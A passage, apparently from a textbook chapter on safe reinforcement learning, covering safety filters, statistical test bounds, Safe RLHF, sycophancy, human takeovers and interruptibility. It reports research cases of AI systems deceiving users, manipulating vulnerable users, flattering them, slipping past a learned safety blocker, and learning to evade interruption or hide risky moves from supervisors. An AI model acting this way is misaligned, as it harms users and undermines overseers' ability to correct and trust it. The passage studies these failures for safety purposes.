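Newer methods try to keep the agent safe from the start of training. ProSh, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, gives the agent a running risk budget, like the robust filter from the previous section, but needs no model of the environment. Instead, a neural network called the backup critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. If the agent's proposed action would exceed its budget, the software mixes the proposal with the action that the critic rates safest.

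Suppose the remaining budget is 0.004 contacts, the agent proposes the shortcut at an expected cost of 0.01, and the safest movement costs nothing. Leaving discounting aside, the software chooses the safest movement with probability

(0.01 − 0.004) / (0.01 − 0) = 0.6

and the shortcut otherwise. That is the same 40% as in the best permitted policy, but the agent now keeps to it during training too.

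The guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimates are never wrong by more than Δ, and the starting budget is at least the lowest cost it considers achievable, then

J_C ≤ d + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

With γ_c = 0.99, the error term is 200 times Δ. An error of 0.001 contacts could therefore add 0.2 contacts per episode to a budget of 0.01. To keep the addition below the budget, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 contacts in every state, including those the arm has rarely visited. A neural network is unlikely to be that accurate early in training.

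ProSh did better in simulation than this bound might suggest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with five other algorithms on six standard tasks, such as running under a speed limit and driving to a goal past hazards. ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout both running tasks, and after a few training steps in two tasks that involved driving in circles. In the two goal tasks, it stayed near or below the limit on average. CPO exceeded the limit in all six tasks, in some even after long training. PPO-Saute was almost always safe but earned very little reward in the goal tasks. The tasks involved no people, and a robot could count as "safe" while breaking the rules several times, because the limits were 10 or 5 units of cost.

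Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, aims for a stronger guarantee, a bound on the probability of any violation during a run. The method is a safety filter that learns from data how the robot moves. It uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. For each action, the software

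1. predicts the result of the action, followed by N steps under a simple backup controller,
2. draws an ellipsoid around the likely states at each step, and
3. allows the action only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in an "invariant set", where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely.

If the check fails, the backup controller takes over. Each check may be wrong with a small probability εₜ, and the chance of a violation in the whole run is at most the sum of these probabilities. For a simulated hopping robot, εₜ was 0.0001 and a run lasted 1,000 steps, so the theory guarantees at least a 90% chance of a safe run. The observed results were better:

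| Method | Simulated tasks with no violations after training | Lowest safety probability in any task |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with Gaussian processes | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 2 of 10 | 0.90 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 of 10 | 0.00 |

The comparison is uneven, as Goodall acknowledges, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller. The new method also violated the limits early in training, before its models had enough data to estimate their uncertainty correctly. On the hopping robot, the backup controller intervened at every step, which kept the robot perfectly safe but meant that the learned policy never controlled it.

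The agent practises inside the learned models, so many of its worst mistakes happen only in simulation. But the proof assumes a backup controller and an invariant set from the start, disturbances within known limits, smooth dynamics and predictions that are close to a normal distribution. Physical contact is not smooth, and a normal distribution is hard to trust for very rare events. At ten commands a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, so a one-in-a-million risk per shift would require an εₜ of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to check against data.

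### What a clean test record shows

When a team cannot prove that a trained policy is safe, it can freeze the policy and test it. If the true contact rate is p and handovers are independent, the chance of n handovers without contact is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the team can rule out every rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

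because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One contact in the n handovers would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Contact rate to rule out | Handovers needed without contact | Working days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 6,000 |

Independent trials are hard to get. If ten workers do 100 handovers each, and the risk depends mainly on who is at the bench, the team has closer to ten independent trials than 1,000. In the extreme case, where the risk depends only on the worker, the bound on the share of workers for whom the arm is dangerous would be 26%.

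The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran each algorithm three times per task, and Goodall five times. If all five runs are safe, we can only be 95% confident that at most 45% of new training runs would be unsafe. If all three are safe, that upper limit is 63%.

Choosing a policy by its test results can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true contact rate of 0.3%, and tests each one in 1,000 handovers. There is a 64% chance that at least one policy has no contacts. If the team deploys that policy and reports only its record, the stated bound on its contact rate will be too low. Computing the bound from a fresh test of the chosen policy would avoid this.

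A simulator can run millions of handovers overnight, but they bound the contact rate only in the simulator. If the simulated and real distributions of handovers differ by at most D in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then

real contact rate ≤ simulated contact rate + D

Three million simulated handovers without contact give a simulated contact rate of at most one in a million. If D is 0.01, the bound on the real arm's contact rate is still about 1%, and another three million simulated handovers would not improve it. The team would also need real data to justify the value of D, since a simulator that leaves out bulky gloves cannot show how often gloves hide a hand from the camera.

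Later updates to the policy weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a new policy differs from the tested one in 0.1% of its decisions, and a handover takes 50 decisions. The two policies could then behave differently in up to 5% of handovers, so a tested bound of 0.3% becomes 5.3%. A continually learning arm changes too often for each new policy to be tested from scratch. If the arm updates its policy every evening after 500 handovers, testing can't establish a bound on any version's contact rate below 3/500, or 0.6%, which would allow three contacts a day. A verified filter avoids this problem because its proof holds for any policy.

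### Separate scores for help and harm

The same mathematics applies to chatbots, where the harm is psychological. A chatbot may encourage somebody's self-destructive plan, confirm a delusion or insult a person in distress. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the state is the user's prompt x and the action is the response y. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score R such that

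P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, A) − R(x, B))))

A lead of one point means that raters would prefer response A about 73% of the time. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Raters who give a single score must weigh help against harm. If one chatbot fully answers a question about how to become a serial killer and another refuses, the answer is more helpful but the refusal is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the two rankings made raters more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

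The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness data trained a cost model C, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every possible response, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that. They settled for a constraint on the average, with a margin d:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

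A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, as it does for the robot arm. The constraint is weaker than a contact budget in one respect: a very safe response has a negative cost that can offset the cost of harmful ones, whereas the number of contacts can't be negative. With no margin, nine harmful responses with a cost of +1 and one very safe response with a cost of −9 would meet the constraint. A larger margin makes such a mixture harder to achieve but does not rule it out.

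Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On an evaluation set with many such prompts, raters marked 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The team also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did less well than the adjustable multiplier.

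*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace a limit on average cost with something stronger. HC-RLHF (2025) gives a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. But a tighter constraint on the cost model's scores does not help if the model scores a harmful response as safe. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misjudged the safety of about one response in seven. Their method also covered only single exchanges, while psychological harm may build up over a long conversation.

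### When people's ratings reward harm

Separate scores rely on people's ratings to identify harm. The ratings fail to do this when users like a harmful response. A common example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

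The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9.

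| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.83 |

With a weight of 20%, training favours the honest answer, and with 30% the flattering one.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is weaker evidence than its account of the tests, because it described the explanation as an early assessment and did not publish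 measurements of how much each change contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training can magnify a small preference for agreement. In the idealised case, training with strength β reweights the original model's responses by their reward:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp(β·R(x, y))

Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correction. The trained model agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 2. If corrections scored higher, the same training would reduce agreement.

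Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions with a false belief attached and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

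Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, and in the example above it would be exactly one point. Like the multiplier in a contact budget, the penalty is just large enough to meet a constraint. They have not tested the correction in full training, and it needs software that can reliably detect agreement, even when the chatbot only implies it.

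How strongly people prefer agreement is less clear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human comparisons. In the set with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the set with the weakest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was also for agreement with true claims, which is appropriate. But for false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, agreeable responses led by 23 percentage points in votes by users of an open website and by only 3 points among crowdworkers. In a project with annotators from five countries, agreeable responses were slightly behind. The preference therefore seems to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and under what instructions.

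### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Ratings from users carry a further risk, because the chatbot can adapt to the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. They used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings.

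| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
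| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users did. The background text described these vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the text did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

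A limit on average harm might not prevent this. If the chatbot harms every vulnerable user and nobody else, the average is 0.02 harmful conversations per user, which satisfies a limit of 0.02. A separate limit for each group would be stricter, but developers would first have to know who is vulnerable.

The researchers first mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the user from travelling, which was harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, that model removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

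When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Training on safety data improved some scores, but the harm in the therapy setting remained. A trial with ordinary users could also miss the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would include a few, but a good average could hide their bad conversations.

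The main weakness of these experiments is that all the ratings were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some were unrealistic. They argue that harm is possible if even a small minority of real users give such ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, since the chatbot usually knows nothing about them.

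Personal information can increase sycophancy even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. This effect was much milder than the behaviour in the therapy experiment, but nobody had trained these models to exploit vulnerable users.

Developers who use ratings from real users tend to combine them with other signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will react to a reply with a heart. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with live reactions across ten updates, but the paper advises against using the model alone because it mainly captures a positive tone. Nie, Guan and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators for Meta's social chatbots (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026).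 They found signals from users too noisy for the main reward and used predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation only to select training examples.

Even so, one of their 15 versions, version 12, engaged real users less than its predecessor did, although it won more than 70% of comparisons according to the reward model for user conversations. It also used far more emojis. A live trial revealed the problem because engagement fell, but it would not reveal that a chatbot was keeping vulnerable people talking by agreeing with them, since that would raise engagement.

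## Human takeovers during learning

A human takeover can sometimes prevent harm that people could otherwise only report afterwards in a rating. The agent proposes an action, and a person watching allows it, blocks it or replaces it with their own. The software records what happened, and the agent learns from it.

A supervisor who takes over a robot arm at the assembly bench has to protect the worker and teach the arm at the same time, and these aims can conflict. Pulling the arm straight back protects the worker, but it is a poor demonstration of how to hand over a part.

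### A person between the agent and its environment

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, put a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. Through this program, a person can change the states the agent observes, the actions that take effect and the rewards. The program does not depend on how the agent learns, so it works with any learning algorithm. To prevent catastrophes, it follows these steps:

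1. The agent proposes action a in state s.
2. If the person considers the action safe, the program passes it on.
3. If not, the program blocks it, reports that the agent is still in state s, and gives a large negative reward.
4. The program stores the pair (s, a) so that it can block the same action automatically next time.

In a small grid world, the person can stop watching once the agent has tried every catastrophic action. A robot arm has infinitely many actions, so a classifier has to learn from the stored examples which new actions to block.

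The person's judgement does not have to be perfect. Suppose they estimate the long-term value of every action with an error of at most β, and the program blocks any action that seems more than 2β worse than the best one. The program then never blocks the truly best action, and each action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state the same bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time, and losses can add up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 4β at every step loses 400β in total.

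The experiments used a program in place of the person. In a simple ball-catching game, the program blocked any action that would have moved the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an agent without this protection performed almost as well as the protected one, but its total reward over that period was about five times worse.

A real arm is harder to protect in this way, because a moving arm cannot stay in its present state. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car with too much momentum to brake in time. The supervisor would have to recognise the danger well before the last action that leads to it.

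### A program that imitates the overseer

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with real overseers on three Atari games. Two members of the team watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and took over from them, and the game returned to normal speed. The team chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment.

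| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions. They caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped completely. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about rare events as it trains on other data. Even an agent that had mastered the game with the blocker in place attempted a catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the team switched off both learning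 and random choice of actions. An arm that keeps learning may therefore always need its safeguard.

In the game Road Runner, an agent found a way around a learned safeguard. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The blocker apparently did not recognise this position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

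The overseers had also made mistakes. After the failure, the team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Even the lower rate would be far too high for a robot, which at ten commands a second would fail about every 17 minutes.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost in human time as

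C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the total number of observations for each catastrophic one. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But ρ rose to around 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. An agent that was already this careful at the start would have required about 110 days of continuous labelling to teach the blocker the same simple rule. A safer agent therefore makes it more expensive to train its safeguard.

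### Learning from corrections on a real robot

HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, also uses takeovers to teach the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. An operator steers the robot by hand controls to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns from them to recognise when the task is complete, which is what earns the reward.
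2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts practising on its own. The operator watches and can take over at any time with a 3D mouse.
4. The policy's own steps go into a second buffer, the reinforcement learning (RL) buffer. The operator's corrections go into both.
5. Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer.

Corrections therefore carry extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 steps and the RL buffer 20,000, the software is nine times as likely to pick a given correction step as a given policy step.

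But the policy does not have to copy the corrections. The software trains a value estimate Q(s, a) to match

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current policy would choose in the next state. A correction gets a high value if it leads towards success, and the policy can replace it when it finds something better. An older method, HG-DAgger (2018), uses similar takeovers but trains the policy to imitate them.

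HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including inserting computer memory and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six. Policies trained by imitation, mostly using HG-DAgger with the same number of corrections, averaged 49.7% success and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Without corrections, HIL-SERL's success on the hardest tasks fell to 48% for inserting memory and zero for the dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations.

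Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, because the software then overestimates the value of the states involved and training can become unstable. They recommend making short, specific corrections and letting the software explore in between.

These results measure completed tasks, not safety around people. The handover task, for example, involved two robot arms. A low-level controller kept contact safe enough for the robot to try random actions, so the operator was not the only protection. Most success rates came from 100 trials, so even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

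### How good the corrections are

A person who stops a bad action may still choose a poor replacement. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. To judge these steps, the team trained a separate policy for each task and used its estimates of how close each state was to success.

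People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and the quality of the robot's latest action made little difference. However, participants were supposed to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding partly reflects the study's protocol. Stalled progress was a weak predictor of individual takeovers. In data held back for testing, a model based on it identified 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct.

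Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The low end is hardly better than chance. Comparing single actions may be unfair to people, since a good correction sometimes begins with a step away from success. But even when whole takeovers were compared, 30.1% left the robot further from success than before.

People may still have been right to stop the robot in the remaining cases. The estimates measured progress on the task, so pulling the arm away from a worker's hand would have counted as a loss. Nobody was in the robot's way during the study. Participants watched two camera views and steered with a simplified control, and the estimates came from a neural network that made errors. The percentages therefore measure how reliable people were as teachers of the task, and are little evidence of how reliably they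 would prevent injuries.

Corrections can be worse on more complicated robots. In *ROVE* (2026), operators wore a motion-capture system and a virtual-reality headset to control a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled their hands back just after taking over. HG-DAgger copied these movements along with the useful ones, and the resulting policy did worse than the one it started from. *ROVE* separates this period of adjustment from the recovery that follows. When the researchers counted the adjustment as part of the recovery, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. This is weak evidence by itself, because with 20 trials per policy the difference is only three trials.

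A safer approach is for the robot to always obey when a supervisor blocks an action, but to treat the supervisor's replacement action only as a suggestion. If the supervisor stops a robot arm near a worker's face, the arm should stop regardless of its value estimates. But it should not learn that every movement the supervisor made afterwards was correct.

### Using corrections without copying them

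The learning method in *Q-OIL* gives the agent a small bonus for actions like the person's, to encourage exploration in that direction. The bonus must not raise the estimated value of the action that caused the takeover. Suppose the arm heads for the worker's face and the supervisor then steers it for ten steps, each with a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a single value estimate could credit the dangerous movement with almost 0.95 points, nearly as much as completing the task.

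Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two value estimates. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second adds the bonus to the person's steps but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier steps. In a task where two arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials. A method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections never completed the task.

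*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a preference. The software stores the person's action together with the action they rejected, and training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. A "gate" controls how strong this push is in each state. Its target follows the formula that reward models use to compare two chatbot responses, with the estimated values Q of the person's and the policy's actions in place of the responses' scores. The target is 0.73 when the person's action is worth one point more than the policy's and 0.27 when it is worth one point less, so the push weakens as the policy improves.

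On a real robot, the method had clear advantages in the harder tasks:

| Task | Preferences (*OHP-RL*) | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 98% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 36% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 16% |

Mo and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator just moves the robot out of danger without showing it how to continue. Success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. With a method that relies more on imitation, it fell from 66% to 30%. Supervisors concerned mainly with safety will often make this kind of correction, so a system used around people should be able to learn from it.

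### Predicting and automating takeovers

An agent can also learn to predict when a person would step in, and avoid those situations. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint robot hand to do this. For each possible action, the software estimates the reward and subtracts penalties for the probability that the attempt ends, the probability of a takeover, and its own uncertainty. Operators usually intervene before the hand drops an object, so predicting a takeover can give an earlier warning than predicting a failure.

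The largest improvement was in a task of pulling open a drawer. By the end of training, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps, compared with 11.3% without the predictions, a reduction of 84%. The success rate without human help was 95% with the predictions and 75% without them. Each task had one operator and one training run per method, so the results may depend on that person's habits.

The operator followed a fixed rule and took over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or drop the object, so the predictions cover only these two risks. They would not cover the robot hitting a passing colleague unless an operator had also intervened to prevent that. Separately, penalizing an agent for predicted takeovers may give it a reason to avoid being interrupted.

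*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) uses software to decide when most interventions begin and end. A learned scheduler chooses among three controllers: the policy in training, a program that guides the robot arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program that carries out a task plan with explicit movements. The scheduler receives the task reward minus small penalties for using help or running a controller for a long time. At intervals, it must leave the policy unassisted to test how well the policy performs. A person can still override everything.

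Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of trials, against 83.67% for HIL-SERL. During training, people controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Including automatic interventions raises the 0.77% to 56.04%, so the low human share mainly shows that software had taken over the operator's work.

The policy did become more independent in at least one task, transferring a ring with the arm. Its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88.33%. These tests are better evidence of independence than the number of human takeovers, but they do not measure whether the policy would be safe near a person.

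### The supervisor as a safety device

Many collisions happen too fast for a person to prevent. If the supervisor needs one second to notice a danger and press a button, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time. If the arm then takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, as assumed earlier, it travels another 0.25 m before it stops. Thumm and Althoff's safety filter checks often enough that the same arm would move only 4 mm between checks.

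When the worker's face is 0.3 m from the arm and stays still, a supervisor with a one-second reaction time can protect it only if the arm moves no faster than about 0.26 m/s. That speed is too fast if the worker leans towards the arm.

One second is an assumption, and the true time depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues measured an average of 0.8 seconds, but that was the time to label an observation in a slowed-down game, so it should not be used as a reaction time. Regaining full control can take much longer than pressing a stop button. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car. They were under no time pressure, so they would probably be faster in an emergency. In *ROVE*, the humanoid stops and waits while the operator moves into a matching pose, which is sensible if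 the robot can stop safely.

People also become less attentive when they watch something for a long time. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was far duller than supervising a robot, so the exact figures may not apply to that work.

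The supervisor of a well-trained agent rarely has to intervene. In Pong, the agent eventually attempted about one catastrophic action per 100,000 observations. At ten observations a second, a supervisor would wait almost three hours for each one and then have to react at once. Training sessions can last that long (the timing belt took six hours), and an arm that learns continually would need supervision on every shift.

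People may also fail to recognise a hazard they are looking at. The overseers in *Trial without Error* were researchers who had chosen the catastrophes and slowed the game down, and they still mislabelled enough frames to weaken the blocker. A supervisor at the bench has less time and must watch a more complicated scene. The worker's elbow may be behind a crate, or the robot arm may start a movement that looks harmless until it speeds up.

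A supervisor is more useful against dangers that develop slowly or that engineers did not foresee. The supervisor might notice that the arm has picked up a cracked part, or that a worker looks unwell. A verified filter can handle movements that leave only a fraction of a second to respond.

### Why fewer takeovers can mislead

Researchers often report a falling takeover rate as a sign of progress. For the operator's workload, it is a good measure. As a measure of safety, it combines how often the agent does something dangerous with how often the supervisor notices. Suppose the supervisor takes over whenever they notice a dangerous movement, and at no other time:

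| Situation | Dangerous movements in 1,000 handovers | Share noticed | Takeovers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert supervisor, early policy | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Alert supervisor, better policy | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Tired supervisor, early policy | 20 | 45% | 9 | 11 |

Takeovers fall by the same amount in the second and third rows. But the worker faces half as many missed dangers as before with the better policy, and more than five times as many when the supervisor is tired.

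Real supervisors also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. If they mostly step in when progress stalls, as in *Q-OIL*, an arm that moves quickly past the worker's face may cause fewer takeovers than one that pauses at a safe distance. Training that rewards the arm for avoiding takeovers could then favour the more dangerous behaviour. The agent might also find movements whose danger the supervisor cannot see, as the Road Runner agent found a corner where the blocker failed to stop it.

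A team can avoid some of these errors by recording danger independently of the supervisor. It can log how often the safety filter replaces an action, how close the arm comes to people, and the arm's speed and energy at those moments. If takeovers fall while the filter replaces actions as often as before, the supervisor may be noticing less of the danger.

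## Why a learning agent might resist or accept being stopped

Takeovers can also become rarer because the agent has learned to avoid them. If a reinforcement learning agent earns less reward whenever somebody stops it, training favours behaviour that leads to fewer stops, even though the agent has no instinct for self-preservation. Although a robot arm at the assembly bench cannot cut the wire to its emergency stop, it could learn to make its riskiest movements behind a crate, where the supervisor doesn't see them.

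Researchers have tried two main ways to remove an agent's incentive to resist being stopped. Some design the learning process so that interruptions don't affect what the agent learns. Others have the agent treat a stop as information about what people want.

### A robot stopped on half its trips

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors for 0.6 points or fetch a box from outside for 1 point. The designers want it to fetch boxes, so the reward is correct. But it rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so the average trip is worth

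0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points

and the robot learns to stay indoors. If it could take a route where nobody can reach it, at a cost of 0.1 points, it would earn 0.9 points per trip. Evading the person would then be its best policy.

An agent can also have an incentive to be stopped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, covers both this incentive and the incentive to resist. If being off is worth 0 and an agent expects to lose points by continuing, it does better by getting itself switched off. An arm that loses 0.01 points per time step and rarely completes a handover could therefore learn to provoke its supervisor into switching it off. In the paper's test, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted when it enters a certain square, and a well-designed agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

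Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data would solve the warehouse problem, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a fast approach to the worker earns 2 points nine times out of ten, and the supervisor stops the tenth just before a contact that would lose the agent 100 points. With the tenth run deleted, the fast approach seems worth 2 points, but without the supervisor it would average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2.

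### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations alone and change its action instead. When somebody presses the button, a separate interruption policy, π_INT, takes over and might, for example, stop all motion. The training data then look as if the agent had chosen to stop. The combined policy is

π_θ(a | s) = θₜ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ·I(s))·π(a | s)

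where π is the agent's own policy, I(s) indicates whether state s calls for an interruption, and θₜ is the probability that the agent complies at time t.

Engineers can make any policy interruptible in this way, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. Safe interruptibility also restricts what the agent learns. For every choice of I and π_INT, there must be a sequence θₜ that rises to 1 and for which

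V*(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ) → 0

in the states that the interrupted agent visits. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve if nobody interrupted again, and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy on the same assumption. Interruptions may bias the agent at first, but the bias has to disappear.

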